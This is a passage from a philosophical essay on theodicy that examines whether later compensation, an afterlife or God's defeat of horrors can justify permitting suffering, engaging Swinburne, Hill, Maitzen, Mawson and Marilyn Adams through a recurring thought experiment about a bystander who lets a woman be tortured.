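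Swinburne (2025), in *Why a Christian God would permit so much human suffering*, gives compensation a more modest place. He begins with parents and the state, who have provided people with existence, care and security since before they could agree to anything. These benefactors may impose some suffering in return. Parents may make a child have painful medical treatment or attend a school she dislikes, and a reasonably just state may tax its citizens. Swinburne puts two restrictions on the right:

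1. The suffering must not outweigh the benefits that the benefactor has provided and can reasonably be expected to provide.
2. The suffering must be the only way in which the benefactor can make possible some comparable good.

If nothing else will save their baby's life, parents in a war zone who let a surgeon operate on it without anaesthetic satisfy both conditions. The good need not go to the person who suffers. Swinburne thinks it is permissible for parents of twin babies to allow a very painful bone marrow transplant from one to save the other, and for a state to conscript young adults to defend everyone else.

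Swinburne holds that God has the same right on a much larger scale, because he has given people far more than any parent gives a child and can give them more in future. He can compensate anyone for earthly suffering with a long good life after death. The same two restrictions apply to him.

This arrangement avoids the mistake shown in the table. The afterlife counts only towards the first restriction, that the sufferer still gains from the relationship as a whole. The second restriction, that the suffering was needed for a good big enough to be worth it, compares D with H and does not include G. So Swinburne cannot justify a horror by supposing a better afterlife, and he doesn't try to.

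He defines a "comparable good" by expected utility. Permitting a free choice makes a comparable good possible when

(probability of the good result × its goodness) − (probability of the bad result × its badness)

is not negative. If the good result is twice as good as the bad one is bad, a one-in-three chance of it is enough. With a good of 150 and a harm of 100, the chance must be at least 40 percent. When God permits someone to choose, Swinburne takes the strength of the person's desires as the measure of the probabilities, so stronger good desires allow God to risk worse outcomes.

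Owen does badly by these standards. He is a stranger who has given Ruth nothing before the torture begins, so he has no benefactor's right over her. A promise of future generosity hardly makes him equivalent to a parent. His case is also weak under the definition of a comparable good. Before the men took Ruth, there may have been a fair chance that they would relent, but by the second day that chance has shrunk. If it is now 5 percent, and their relenting would still be worth 150, the expected value is 7.5 − 95, or −87.5. A case for letting people make a choice doesn't automatically extend to letting them finish carrying it out.

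Swinburne needs goods that could be worth a horror even when the choice goes badly, and he proposes two. The first is that someone who faces torture or a terrible disease can make a final commitment to the good, for example by refusing to betray friends, and so make herself a saint. The second is that very bad people can permanently reject goodness. Swinburne thinks God would be desperate to save them but should eventually respect their answer, as a rejected suitor should eventually stop proposing. He also thinks horrors have a limit, which he calls "God's safety barrier", since nobody suffers on earth for more than a hundred years or so and intense torture usually kills within days.

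These goods do depend on the horror, as the second restriction requires, but they may not have existed in the cellar. The men wanted to break Ruth's mind, and a person whose mind has broken cannot choose sanctity. Swinburne can point to victims who did choose it, but a general justification must also cover those who couldn't. He remarks that God can give sufferers a better and longer life afterwards, but for these victims that meets only the first restriction.

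If horrors give people the chance to become saints, God seems unfair to those who never suffer any. Swinburne replies that God may give them the chance after death. He proposes understanding the Roman Catholic Purgatory, a state in which souls become ready for heaven, as a place where people make serious and painful choices. The Orthodox churches hold no definite view about people who die neither saintly nor wicked, which leaves room for something similar. Anyone capable of moral choice would then have to cope with a horrendous evil, or at least try hard to, before enjoying heaven, which Swinburne calls a "hard consequence". It also makes the afterlife much less like Owen's healing, because for most people it would begin with more of the suffering that the healing was supposed to make up for.

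### Victims who would not otherwise exist

Ruth exists in every row of the table. This assumption is plainly true for Owen's choices, but several philosophers have questioned it for God's. If God had prevented all horrors from the beginning, history would have gone so differently that nobody now alive would have been born. So there would be no outcome in which God prevents the evils and still gives the actual victims the good life.

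Vince Vitale came to this idea after finding fault with the usual approach. Vitale (2012), in *Horrendous Evils and the Ethical Perfection of God*, distinguishes permitting a harm to avoid a greater harm, as when a dentist drills to save a tooth, from permitting it to produce a *pure benefit*, one that averts no greater harm. The legal philosopher Seana Shiffrin had made the term familiar in the ethics of procreation. Vitale argues that theodicies that justify horrors by pure benefits don't account for how much harder horrors are to justify than ordinary pains, or for how much less a pure benefit can justify than avoiding a greater harm can. The table doesn't account for the second difference either, since it counts a benefit of 150 the same as avoiding a harm of 150. If Vitale is right, even the bottom row of the table doesn't show that Owen may stand back.

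Vitale (2020), in *Non-Identity Theodicy*, proposes a different kind of justifying good, the people themselves. He takes the core of the argument from Robert Adams, who developed a suggestion of Leibniz's. On this argument, God's policy of allowing evil does not wrong the people he creates, because they could not have existed without it. God also offers each of them a life that is a great good on the whole. His motive is love for these particular people, like that of parents who would not exchange their child for one who would suffer less. Vitale calls this love gracious because it does not depend on its objects being the best available.

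The name comes from Derek Parfit's *non-identity problem*, a puzzle about choices that affect who will exist. In one of Parfit's cases, a generation can either use up its resources, leaving everyone after several centuries with a life barely worth living, or conserve them, so that everyone does well indefinitely. Because the choice changes who is born, the badly off people of the future cannot complain that conservation would have been better for them, yet using up the resources seems wrong. Anyone who excuses God on the ground that victims owe their existence to his policy must explain why the same reasoning doesn't excuse this generation.

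Hill, in *Why God Allows Undeserved Horrendous Evil*, tries to do so. He claims that God may permit a creature's horrendous suffering if five conditions hold:

1. God gives the creature an infinitely good existence after the resurrection.
2. God makes many other creatures with infinitely good lives who could not have existed without the creature's suffering.
3. God permits horrendous suffering at least partly so that such creatures may exist.
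4. The creature itself could not have existed if God had permitted no horrendous suffering.
5. God has no special obligation, such as a promise, to prevent this particular suffering.

The generation that uses up its resources acts selfishly, gives later people lives barely worth living, and excludes the happier people who might have lived. Hill's God, by contrast, acts for his creatures' sake, gives them an existence that is infinitely good as a whole, and can create people who never suffer in addition to those who do.

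Hill recognizes that compensation alone is not enough. If God only counterbalanced a creature's suffering, he writes, the creature could complain that the suffering was pointless, because everyone could have received the same goods without it. This is close to Abu Hashim's objection, and Hill's second, third and fourth conditions are his answer to it. He admits that the theodicy explains the first suffering in evolutionary history less well than later suffering, because the first sufferer did not owe its existence to earlier horrors.

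His fourth condition needs a demanding claim about identity. God could surely have made someone exactly like Ruth by a miracle, without any violent history. Hill replies that this person would be a duplicate of Ruth. On the view he adopts, a creature would not have existed if the process that assembled its materials had been too different. He argues that it is hard to say how much difference is too much, and that allowing none avoids the vagueness. He also argues that the view allows theists to explain evil, but this can persuade only people who already want the explanation. Many people will find it easier to believe that they would still have existed after a small, painless change in the history of the egg and sperm they came from.

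The theodicy has the most difficulty with evils within a person's own lifetime. Ruth already existed when the men took her, so pressing the switch could not have prevented her existence. Vitale concedes that defenders of the theodicy can claim that people *could* not have existed without earlier evils. For evils in people's own lifetimes, they can claim only that those people *would* not have existed if God's general policy had been different. He accepts that this helps only if God has some good reason for the policy. Otherwise, we could expect God to create Ruth and then protect her.

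Robert Adams gives two replies. First, people do not always give priority to those who already exist. A generation may accept more suffering for itself to keep a free society or a culture alive, even though this changes who will be born. Second, no one who has benefited from a policy may ask for an exception to it. If earlier horrors made Ruth's life possible, she can't reasonably demand that God drop the policy when it harms her. The second reply has some force against the complaint that God singled Ruth out, but much less if the policy could include exceptions, since opening one cellar door would not end the policy. It would still change who is born later, but those people might be just as lovable.

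Adams adds an argument about hindsight. People care about their actual friendships, projects and history. He thinks that Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing at nineteen months, could reasonably not have wished for a life without that loss, because that life would have contained almost nothing she came to love. Vitale extends this to eternity, when any earthly evil will be so far in the past that a person may no longer wish it away. Adams grants that someone looking ahead to an evil has every reason to prefer the life without it. Ruth was in that position on the first day, when Owen made his decision.

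The theodicy is also hard to reconcile with some beliefs about freedom. To bring about particular people, God would have to control history in such detail that human choices might not be free. Vitale therefore offers a second version, in which God aims at beings of our type, who can be what they are only in a world where horrors can happen. This version loses some of the first version's appeal, which came from God's love for particular people.

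Hill also has to explain why people should not stand by as God does, a worry that Maitzen has developed into an argument against theism. Hill answers that God has commanded us to help because he wants a world in which creatures also look out for one another. On this answer, Owen is obligated to help only if God has given that command, and the answer doesn't explain to someone who doesn't believe in God what Owen did wrong.

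### What an infinite gift changes

The gifts considered so far have been finite. If the afterlife lasts for ever and each day in it is good, its total value may be infinite. If it is, subtracting 100 for the torture still leaves infinity, so permitting the torture and giving heaven has the same value, +∞, as preventing the torture and giving heaven.

Hill uses this to argue that his theodicy suits utilitarianism, the view that acts are right when they produce the most well-being. Vitale and Robert Adams had thought they must reject utilitarianism. Hill lists God's options as creating us, creating similar beings who don't suffer, or creating both, and gives each the value +∞. He reasons that if the options don't differ in utility, then for a utilitarian they don't differ morally. He thinks the same holds for average well-being, since each person's total is infinite either way.

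This result does not help the case for permission, because it applies to far too much. The total would still be +∞ if the torture lasted a million years. It would also be +∞ if the torture served no purpose, which makes the search for a further good unnecessary. Preventing the torture, or healing Ruth on earth, would not change the total either. Because no finite harm changes an infinite total, the total gives no basis for deciding which finite harms an agent may permit.

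There is a better way to compare two endless lives, which is to go through them day by day. Suppose each day of the afterlife is worth 1, and Ruth has the same afterlife whether or not Owen presses the switch. After T days her two possible totals are

T − 100 if he permits the torture, and

T if he prevents it.

The gap between the two lives is 100 after a year and still 100 after a billion years. One life is better during the three days in the cellar and equal on every other day, so it is the better life overall, even though both last forever. On this comparison, the infinite gift cancels out as the finite one did, because both lives include it. The infinite gift also guarantees that Pruss's condition (b) holds for every harm that ends, so condition (b) no longer separates the harms an agent may permit from those he may not.

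Infinite time gives more support to Pruss's first argument, that the goods for which God permits evil last for ever. A good that *depends* on the harm does not cancel out when we compare permitting the harm with preventing it. Suppose a tiny everlasting good, worth 0.01 a day, could exist only if the torture happened. After 10,000 days, a little over twenty-seven years, it would make up for the torture's disvalue of 100, and from then on permitting the torture would have the better total. If such goods exist, God could have a reason, unavailable to any being with a limited future, to permit a horror.

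Pruss has in mind goods of great worth, such as a character formed by free choice, but the argument from endless duration works equally well for trivial ones. A faint pleasure felt once a day for eternity would eventually outweigh any torture that comes to an end, provided the pleasure could not exist without the torture. Anyone who would refuse to permit Ruth's torture for the sake of that pleasure must think that whether to permit it depends on something besides the eventual total.

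## The argument that compensation is not justification

If the eventual total doesn't settle what an agent may permit, it may matter how the later good is connected with the earlier horror. Maitzen thinks a good to the victim can justify someone in permitting her suffering only if the suffering itself brings the good about. He uses this idea to argue against God's existence, but it applies to Owen as well, because Ruth's torture did nothing to bring about her fifty good years.

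### What "produces" rules out

Maitzen starts from a principle that the philosopher Jeff Jordan named *theodical individualism*. It holds that God would never let a person suffer, undeservedly and against her will, unless the suffering itself eventually produced a net benefit for her. The principle leaves out deserved suffering because some people think criminals ought to suffer, and voluntary suffering because Maitzen sees nothing wrong with God's letting someone endure the pain of giving bone marrow to a stranger. Jordan found support for the principle among believers, including Marilyn Adams and Eleonore Stump, and critics of theism, including William Rowe.

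Stump held that a good God could allow an evil only if the evil itself produces a benefit for the sufferer that God could not have produced without it. An afterlife that God could give to anyone, whatever she had gone through, doesn't meet this condition. In Maitzen's view, such a gift may compensate the sufferer, but it can't justify God in having let her suffer.

Maitzen (2019), in *Normative Objections to Theism*, illustrates the difference between compensation and justification with a child's visit to the doctor. The parents let a stranger give the child a painful injection, and afterwards the child gets a lollipop. The lollipop is mere compensation. The parents are justified by the immunity, which they could not have given the child in any better way. If the syringe had contained only salt water, a bigger lollipop or even a bicycle would not explain why they allowed the injection, since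 they could have bought either one without it. This example also fits Owen better than Maitzen's example of a court that orders payment for a harm, because there the payer caused the harm, whereas the parents, like Owen, only allowed something to happen.

### From the principle to atheism

Slightly reworded, Maitzen's argument has nine steps.

1. If God exists and theodical individualism is true, then undeserved, involuntary suffering must always benefit the sufferer in the end.
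2. If such suffering must always benefit the sufferer, then either nobody ever has a duty to prevent it, or the duty comes entirely from God's commands.
3. People sometimes do have a duty to prevent such suffering, and the duty doesn't come entirely from God's commands.
4. So it is false that such suffering must always benefit the sufferer.
5. So either God does not exist or theodical individualism is false.
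6. If not even God may treat people merely as means, then theodical individualism is true.
7. Not even God may treat people merely as means.
8. So theodical individualism is true.
9. So God does not exist.

Maitzen supports the second step with his example of the painful but beneficial vaccine. If God guarantees that all suffering works this way, then letting David Rothenberg's father set him on fire is like letting a nurse vaccinate him. A believer might answer that we should save David because God has told us to. Jordan objects that this replaces compassion with obedience, and Maitzen agrees. He adds that cultures with no belief in God recognise the same duty, and that God would hardly command a misguided sympathy that made us stop useful vaccinations.

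The sixth step concerns fairness. Maitzen imagines Jack, who is dying in unbearable pain. God allows the pain because nothing else would lead Jill, who has always ignored Jack's affection, to send him a get-well card of her own free will. Jack reads the card just before he dies, and news of his suffering brings his hospital generous donations. But Jack would not think the card remotely worth the pain, even if he knew that God had no other way of getting it to him. Maitzen thinks God has treated Jack unfairly, however much other people gain.

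### The dilemma

Anyone who cites Ruth's own later good to defend an all-powerful agent for letting her be tortured has to explain how that good is related to the torture. There seem to be two possibilities.

- The good depended on the torture. Then stopping the torture would have cost Ruth the good. This clears the agent, but it also clears anyone else who stood at the switch, and bystanders seem to lose their duty to save torture victims.
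- The good merely came afterwards. Then bystanders keep their duty, because Ruth could have had the good without the torture. But the good no longer explains why the agent let the torture happen.

Appealing to other people's good would avoid both difficulties, but Maitzen thinks that this treats Ruth as Jack was treated, merely as a means.

Making the good depend on the torture also has the odd result that the worse the suffering, the more reason a believer has to think it necessary for the sufferer's own good, and the less reason to prevent it. We might accept a child's brief headache as the way the world works, but it is harder to believe that a perfect God would let a child be tortured for nothing. Maitzen calls this "reverse triage" in a short article for the magazine Free Inquiry (2010). He offers it as a separate objection, which applies even if believers can keep some duty to prevent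 suffering.

Whether the order reverses depends on how confident the believer is that the suffering is necessary, because the stakes rise with the suffering. Suppose a headache counts as 1 and torture as 100, and that people whose suffering is necessary end up better off overall by as much as the suffering was bad. Preventing a headache that is certainly pointless is worth 1. Preventing torture that has a 40 percent chance of being necessary is worth 60 − 40, or 20, so the torture still gives the stronger reason to act. The order reverses only when that chance gets close to one half. But someone who accepts theodical individualism is certain that God permits no horror except for the victim's good, so the objection applies to her.

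### Being past caring

Some believers think a good that merely follows a horror can justify permitting it, if the good is large enough. Maitzen calls this view "Heaven Swamps Everything". On this view, David's eternal bliss justifies God in letting him burn, even though he could have had the bliss without the fire. Maitzen suspects the view is appealing because we imagine that people in heaven bear no grudges, and that the worst suffering on earth seems like nothing to them beside infinite happiness.

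He replies that a person can stop minding a wrong even though nothing justified it. If adults who suffered abuse as children took drugs that removed their desire to complain, they would still have a legitimate complaint. A believer could object that drugs cloud people's judgment, while the blessed may see more clearly than anyone on earth. But if the blessed see that God was right to permit the horror, they must see a reason that justified it, and the size of their happiness is not that reason. Forgiveness doesn't justify the horror either, because people forgive only what they take to be a wrong. If Ruth forgives Owen, she still thinks he should have pressed the switch. Maitzen thinks that if every victim eventually consented to her suffering, bystanders would lose their duty to prevent it, just as they would if every victim benefited.

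### Does a guaranteed benefit cancel the duty to help?

According to several replies, suffering always benefits the sufferer, but bystanders should prevent it anyway. Stump, whom Maitzen quotes, argued that God can see into people's hearts and judge what suffering will do them good, but we can't, so it is reasonable for us to remove as much suffering as we can. She added that trying to help is likely to improve our characters.

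Maitzen answers that ordinary morality makes saving David a duty, whereas Stump has shown only that saving him would be reasonable. He also thinks that someone who deprives a sufferer of a benefit in order to improve her own character has her priorities backwards. The appeal to ignorance has another weakness, because a person who is sure that God allows only beneficial suffering doesn't need to know how David's suffering will benefit him. Parents who know nothing about immunology can likewise be confident in a vaccine if they completely trust the doctor who recommends it.

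Rob Lovering, in *Does Ordinary Morality Imply Atheism?*, gives a more careful version of the appeal to ignorance. In his example, Miller and Lewis can each stop David's father. Miller knows that if anyone does, David's uncle and his gang will seize the boy, torture him and his siblings for weeks, and then set them all on fire. Lewis knows nothing about the uncle. Miller may let the father go ahead, but Lewis still has to stop him, and Lovering concludes that God's reasons don't release us from our duties. But Lewis doesn't know that Miller has a reason for not stepping in. Suppose Lewis knew that Miller was perfectly informed, loved David, could easily stop the father and was choosing not to. Lewis would then have strong evidence that a rescue would make things worse for David. A believer who accepts theodical individualism has this sort of evidence about God.

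Lovering's main reply is stronger. He rejects the Recipient's Benefit Principle, which says that nobody can have a duty to prevent an act that benefits its recipient on the whole. Suppose a doctor is about to force a beneficial operation on Smith, an ordinary adult with rational grounds for refusing it. Most people think anyone who could stop the doctor should. Lovering proposes instead that, other things being equal, we ought to prevent seriously immoral acts. This explains why we should also stop someone from forcibly vaccinating an unwilling man of thirty-six but need not stop the vaccination of an unwilling child of six, who isn't yet able to make such decisions.

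Maitzen doubts that a duty to prevent every seriously immoral act is plausible, since it would keep him very busy, but he accepts it for the sake of argument. He denies that burning David would be seriously immoral if David needed it. His example is the old treatment for rabies, which required stabbing a child's abdomen twenty-one times with a long needle. It would be seriously wrong to do this to a child to spare everyone else in the world a mild headache, but doctors were right to do it to save the child from rabies.

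This seems a good answer where the victim is a small child. The vengeful motive of David's father doesn't weaken it, since we would not have to stop a spiteful nurse from giving a child a vaccine he needed. But the rabies case doesn't affect Smith's case. Ruth is also an adult, and she had good reason to refuse the cellar, so a bystander ought to have freed her even if the torture would have benefited her. Lovering's reply therefore holds for adults, and it also counts against step 3 of the argument for Owen. Smith's operation serves a good and leaves him better off, yet a bystander who could stop the doctor should do so.

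Byerly (2018), in *Ordinary morality does not imply atheism*, argues that all arguments of Maitzen's type overlook merely potential suffering, which also affects what we ought to do. Theodical individualism covers only suffering that God permits, and if a bystander prevents a horror, God has not permitted it. The example of a surgeon shows why this might matter. If she operates only on people who will benefit, it doesn't follow that everyone in her waiting room needs an operation. Similarly, a bystander who sees the men dragging Ruth towards the cellar can't infer that torture would benefit her merely because it has benefited all its past victims.

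The difficulty is that God will stop the torture if it would not benefit Ruth, so a bystander who does nothing can be sure that she will either escape or gain. Maitzen uses this point against Byerly's further doubt that God can make just any evil necessary for a benefit. God can see in time which evils aren't necessary and prevent them. Byerly is right that benefits from past suffering don't show that threatened suffering would be beneficial, but if God never fails to step in, the only suffering left for the bystander to prevent would be beneficial.

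A more promising reply separates the suffering from God's permission of it. Daniel Howard-Snyder and other critics say that God's *permitting* an evil must benefit the sufferer, but the evil itself need not. Suppose a head teacher doesn't break up playground quarrels, because children never learn to settle their own quarrels if adults always do it for them. All the children benefit from this policy, including a girl someone is pushing around today. She doesn't lose that benefit if a classmate protects her, so the classmate may have a duty to step in that the head teacher lacks.

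Maitzen answers that God is always better equipped than any human bystander, so God can't be blameless where a human being has a duty to act. But the head teacher is also better equipped than the classmate, and being more able to help doesn't settle who ought to help if one person's restraint does some good and the other's does none. This reply logically avoids the dilemma, since it explains the permission by a benefit to the victim and leaves bystanders with their duty. It is much harder to apply to horrors. No head teacher could let someone torture a child in the playground for the sake of the children's independence. Owen's restraint gave Ruth nothing, but it is also hard to name anything she gained from God's restraint that was worth three days in the cellar.

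### The same good with or without the suffering

In *On God, Suffering, and Theodical Individualism*, Gellman accepts theodical individualism for the sake of argument and tries to show that we still have a duty to prevent suffering. He supposes that God will bring each person to the highest level of good God can produce for her, whether or not she undergoes a particular suffering. If she does suffer, God draws enough good out of the suffering to bring her to the same level. Gellman says this is a result of her history and not compensation.

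In *On Gellman's Attempted Rescue*, Maitzen (2010) replies that calling the good something other than compensation doesn't make it depend on the suffering. If the person would have reached the same level anyway, it is hard to see how her reaching it could justify God in permitting what she went through. He is right, because a good she would have had anyway cancels out when we compare permitting her suffering with preventing it, just as Owen's gift did when we made the same comparison for the torture.

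Gellman also proposes a rule for when anyone may let a person suffer. The benefit to the sufferer must far outweigh the suffering. The sufferer must also end up either far better off than if the agent had prevented the suffering, or no worse off while the world becomes significantly better. This rule is much stricter than step 3 of the argument for Owen because it requires a comparison with prevention. Owen fails it, since Ruth would have done better if he had pressed the switch and still given her the fifty years.

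Gellman says that his rule binds God as well as human beings. Maitzen points out that if it does, then whatever God may permit, we may permit too, and our duty disappears again. Gellman answers that God has obligations to everyone at once and may have to let one person suffer to meet an obligation to another. Maitzen can't see how a perfect being could face such a conflict. Maitzen sometimes has to ask a friend to pick up Jack because he has promised to collect Jill at the same time and can't be in two places, but an all-powerful God doesn't have that limitation. Gellman's reply works only if some obligations conflict in a way that even unlimited power couldn't resolve.

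### Letting one person suffer for others

Jordan thinks that belief in God together with theodical individualism would corrupt ordinary morality, and advises believers to give up theodical individualism. Hasker (1992), in *The necessity of gratuitous evil*, similarly denies that a perfect God must prevent every pointless evil, because always doing so would undermine morality. Kraay, in *Excessive Gratuitous Evil*, notes that Hasker has since used this criticism against another argument for atheism. Jordan and Hasker agree with Maitzen that the three beliefs conflict, but they keep the belief in God. Their reasoning is as valid as Maitzen's, but a believer who accepts it must be prepared to say that God may let Ruth suffer when she does not benefit from it.

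Hasker suggests two ways other people might benefit from God's permitting horrors. Morality keeps significance that it would largely lose if God prevented all serious harm, and human beings sometimes get the chance to do the right thing because God holds back. Maitzen (2017), in *Perfection, Evil, and Morality*, replies that serious moral duties matter only because there are serious dangers. Courage and compassion would be no more valuable in a world without suffering than physical strength would be in a world without anything heavy. Against the second suggestion, he imagines a champion swimmer, already dressed for swimming, who sees a toddler drowning in a metre of water. She may not stand back so that a novice who has just arrived can be the rescuer. This example seems decisive against holding back merely to give others an opportunity. Maitzen's claim about courage is more open to dispute,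 since some philosophers, including Chisholm, have thought courage good in itself.

Mawson (2011) argues in *Theodical Individualism* that we don't accept a similar principle for human beings. An officer has to get his platoon through dangerous country. The safest plan is to send one man ahead to draw enemy fire, but nobody volunteers, so the officer picks a conscript by lot, knowing the man will be severely wounded and get nothing in return. Most people think the officer does right. Maitzen answers cases like this in *Free Inquiry*. He accepts that doctors may quarantine a patient or treat the most urgent cases first, but only because their knowledge and power are limited. An officer who could move his men to safety by snapping his fingers ought to do that.

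Mawson replies that a limit set by logic would excuse God just as a practical limit excuses the officer. He thinks there is such a limit, because God can't create several beings with significant freedom and also guarantee that they never inflict pointless harm on each other. This shows that theodical individualism remains open to doubt until someone rules out limits of this kind. Whether freedom is valuable enough to justify the harm is a separate question. Maitzen quotes Derk Pereboom, who says that from the ordinary moral point of view an evildoer's freedom is "a weightless consideration, not merely an outweighed consideration". If Pereboom is right, the good that step 2 of the argument for Owen relies on had no value.

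Mawson gives compensation a limited part in justifying harm. He imagines parents whose son will die without a bone marrow transplant that only a sibling could provide. Partly for this reason, they have a second child and let doctors take the marrow in a painful operation while she is a baby. They love her for her own sake and give her a splendid life that more than makes up for the pain, and when she is older she endorses what they did. Mawson thinks the parents acted permissibly, although the pain did not benefit her and she would have had the same life without it.

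If he is right, theodical individualism is too strict as a rule for parents, and the quality of the girl's later life helps make their decision fair to her. But their reason for allowing the operation was her brother's need. If they had allowed it for no purpose and then given her the same splendid life, they would have wronged her. Owen also gave Ruth a splendid life, but nobody's survival depended on his leaving the switch alone.

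## Defeating horrors within the victim's own life: Marilyn Adams and her critics

The parents in Mawson's example can defend the transplant by pointing to their son's need. Marilyn Adams thinks nobody can defend God this way, because no reason humans can think of comes close to justifying horrors. She still believes God can be good to the people who suffer them, provided he defeats the horrors within their own lives. She therefore expects more of God's repair than Pruss or Swinburne does, but she doesn't offer it as a justification.

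### Why balancing off is not enough

Timpe and Cobb (2017), in *Disability and the Theodicy of Defeat*, explain that for Adams, God is good to a person only if he guarantees them a life that is a great good to them on the whole and defeats, within that life, any horror they have taken part in. If God did for someone only what Owen did for Ruth, he would not defeat the horror.

Adams insists on defeat because she thinks people are "meaning-makers", who try to make sense of their lives, and a horror can leave someone unable to see how hers could make sense. More happiness raises the total good in the victim's life without helping her make sense of it. The victim might agree that her life had been good on balance and still think the horror detracts from it. Adams also denies that harms simply add up. Even if God balanced off each evil in a life separately, the life as a whole might still give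 a reason to doubt his goodness.

Ruth is an awkward case for this argument because it isn't obvious that she lacks anything. Many people live well without ever fitting the terrible episodes in their past into a larger story. Davies (2001), reviewing Adams's book in *Adams, Horrendous Evils and the Goodness of God*, objects that she mostly assumes that God's goodness is in serious doubt unless people end up effectively grateful for the horrors in their lives. He adds that one might equally say that any evil at all puts God's goodness in doubt. Adams can reply that a perfectly loving God with unlimited power should do better than Owen. But someone with a more modest idea of love might be satisfied with a full recovery and a happy life.

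God must also defeat the horror in the victim's life, not just in the history of the world. John Hick thought that evils help immature human beings grow into better ones, a process he called soul-making. Some evils seem to improve nobody, but Hick suggested that even these help, since people sympathise more with a sufferer when they can't see her suffering as good for her. According to Thurow's *Mystical Body Theodicy* (2018), Adams objected that this benefit is too general to count as goodness to the victim. It wouldn't be enough for God to show the victim in heaven how much others had learned from her. Adams wants God to be good to her while she is suffering, and a lesson in heaven comes too late for that, as did Owen's healing in the second week.

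Finally, victims have to recognise the meaning of their suffering and make it their own. If Ruth's suffering had connected her with some great good but she never found out, Adams would say that the suffering had objective meaning, but that this was not enough to defeat it.

Adams uses an example from ordinary life, the friendship of two soldiers, Ralph and Sam, who went through horrors together in the trenches. They didn't go to war to make friends, would not have enlisted if they had known how bad it would be, and would never want to go through it again. But they don't wish the experience away, because it has become part of one of the most valuable relationships in their lives. Whether this amounts to consenting to it afterwards is a separate question. Adams points out that people can be friends without sharing horrors. Her standard is looser than Chisholm's definition, which would treat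 the friendship as a separate good if it would have been just as valuable without the war. She cares more about how the evil fits into something the person treasures.

### Four ways God might defeat a horror

Thurow sorts Adams's proposals into four models:

- God suffers with victims and has compassion on them. Their suffering then makes them resemble God, who redeems people by absorbing evil instead of striking back at it.
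- Suffering gives the victim a view into God's inner life, where she can see how deep his love is.
- God welcomes victims to heaven, thanks them for what they went through as part of his creation, and rewards them publicly.
- God became a human being in Jesus and suffered a horror himself on the cross, so victims can identify their suffering with his.

Adams proposed the view into God's inner life in "Redemptive Suffering" (1986). Chandra (2007), in *Ontological and Value Incommensuration*, reports that she wrote it partly because her spiritual director had challenged her to explore how Jesus solved the problem of evil. Some prominent Christian philosophers thought such ideas were irrelevant because sceptics like Mackie were not attacking specifically Christian doctrines. Adams disagreed, arguing that a believer accused of holding contradictory beliefs may use all of them in her answer, including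 beliefs about goods that the sceptic doesn't recognise. This seems a fair reply to the charge of contradiction, but it gives someone who doubts that God exists no reason to think that anyone has ever defeated a horror in these ways.

It is hard to see what view of God Ruth could have had in the cellar, where she saw only what the men were doing to her. Adams doesn't need to claim that she had one at the time. Adams (2002), in *Neglected Values, Shrunken Agents, Happy Endings*, describes what God has to do for anyone who has taken part in a horror:

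1. He identifies with her part in the horror, which makes it a part of her relationship with him.
2. He heals her and teaches her to take in some of the meaning that this gives it.
3. He moves her permanently to a place where horrors no longer threaten her.

Owen healed Ruth, and he could have found her a safer place to live. But suppose he had also tried to identify with her by going down to the cellar on the first day and letting the men torture him beside her, without ever pressing the switch. Ruth might have been grateful for the company, but when she learned about the switch, she would surely think he should have pressed it instead. If God's company in suffering is worth more than Owen's, it must be because God himself is such a great good, and not only because he shares the pain.

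The idea that God thanks victims publicly comes from Adams's view that moral language misses much of what is wrong with horrors. Her example is a man who rapes a woman and then cuts off her arms with an axe. She thinks it is true but superficial to say that he has wronged her morally, because he has also degraded and shamed her. On this view, such a victim needs honour as well as justice, and no honour could be greater than God's.

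The two men in the cellar also took part in a horror, so God would have to defeat their part in it too. Adams believed that God would eventually save everyone. Katherin Rogers objected that this makes the story of salvation the same for victims and perpetrators. In reply, Adams agreed that the story is the same at a high level of abstraction, but said that victims and perpetrators differ hugely in what they have to face and how much they must change. She imagined perpetrators weeping with relief that there is enough goodness to compensate their victims. Davies thinks she gives no serious reason to believe that God saves everyone. If justice requires God to damn some people, he can't defeat the horrors in their lives, and Adams's account fails for them.

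### A good beyond comparison

All of these models rely on Adams's claims that God is an *incommensurate* good, one that no quantity of finite goods or evils can match, and that closeness to God is incommensurately good for human beings. We can picture this by giving each life two scores, one for closeness to God and one for everything else. We compare the second scores only when two lives are equally close to God, just as we alphabetize two words by their second letters only when their first letters match.

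Suppose Ruth ends up close to God, which makes the first number in her score 1. With the invented figures used earlier, her life scores (1, 900) with the torture and (1, 1000) without it. Both lives are better than any life that scores (0, *n*), however large *n* is. So no finite torture could stop Ruth's life from being a great good to her. But we still have to say what it would mean for God to defeat the torture.

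The torture might bring Ruth closer to God than she would otherwise have been. Her life would then score something like (1.1, 900), which beats (1, 1000). But it also beats (1, 1,000,000), so the torture would have been worth more to her than any amount of earthly happiness, and a neighbour who opened the cellar door would have made her much worse off. This is the most extreme form of Maitzen's worry about the duty to prevent suffering.

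Alternatively, the torture might give Ruth a different but no greater closeness to God. Her life still scores (1, 900), but the three days are now part of something she treasures, and the neighbour would still have been right to open the door. Adams's remarks about the soldiers suggest she has something like this in mind.

The theologian John Cobb questioned how seeing God face to face could adequately compensate people who have been through horrors if everyone eventually does so. Victims ought to receive something better than everyone else, but nothing is better than an incommensurate good. Adams can answer that victims will know God in a special way, because Jesus also went through a horror. Thurow isn't sure this is enough, since victims might instead have avoided the horror, suffered some lesser evils, and had a different but comparable closeness to God. In terms of the scores, Ruth could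 reasonably ask why (1, 900) should make up for missing (1, 1000).

Thurow's remedy draws on the Christian teaching that the followers of Jesus form one body with him as its head. He argues that God can defeat some evils through goods that come from uniting humanity in love, and that this ties a victim's horror more closely to her relationship with God. He also wants to answer Philip Quinn's complaint that Adams explains how God might redeem individuals but leaves out the evils of whole societies. Quinn's example was a system that lets homeless people spend winter nights on subway grates in Manhattan while others live in luxury. Thurow's proposal may well fit such cases better than Adams's models do. But he offers it as an account of why God might *allow* evil, and the more a victim's suffering contributes to other people's unity, the closer he comes to the kind of reason that Adams refuses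 to give.

### Victims who cannot make sense of their lives

Adams wants victims to recognise the meaning of what they went through, but some can't. She thinks only someone who can make sense of her life, or could develop the ability to, can suffer a horror. This requires self-consciousness and a mind that stays unified over time. Babies count because they normally develop these abilities, but she excludes people whose brains are severely deficient.

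Andrew Chignell, David Basinger and Nathan Nobis have disputed whether God needs to do more than balance off some suffering, particularly that of infants. Adams's reason for requiring defeat can seem to suggest that balancing off is enough in such cases. A baby who dies after a week of pain has no understanding of her life for the pain to disrupt, so a long and happy afterlife may seem to be all she needs.

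One difficulty with this view is that the baby may grow up in the afterlife, and she may well ask what to make of a life that began with a week of pain. It would also be strange if a loving God did less for victims just because they understood less.

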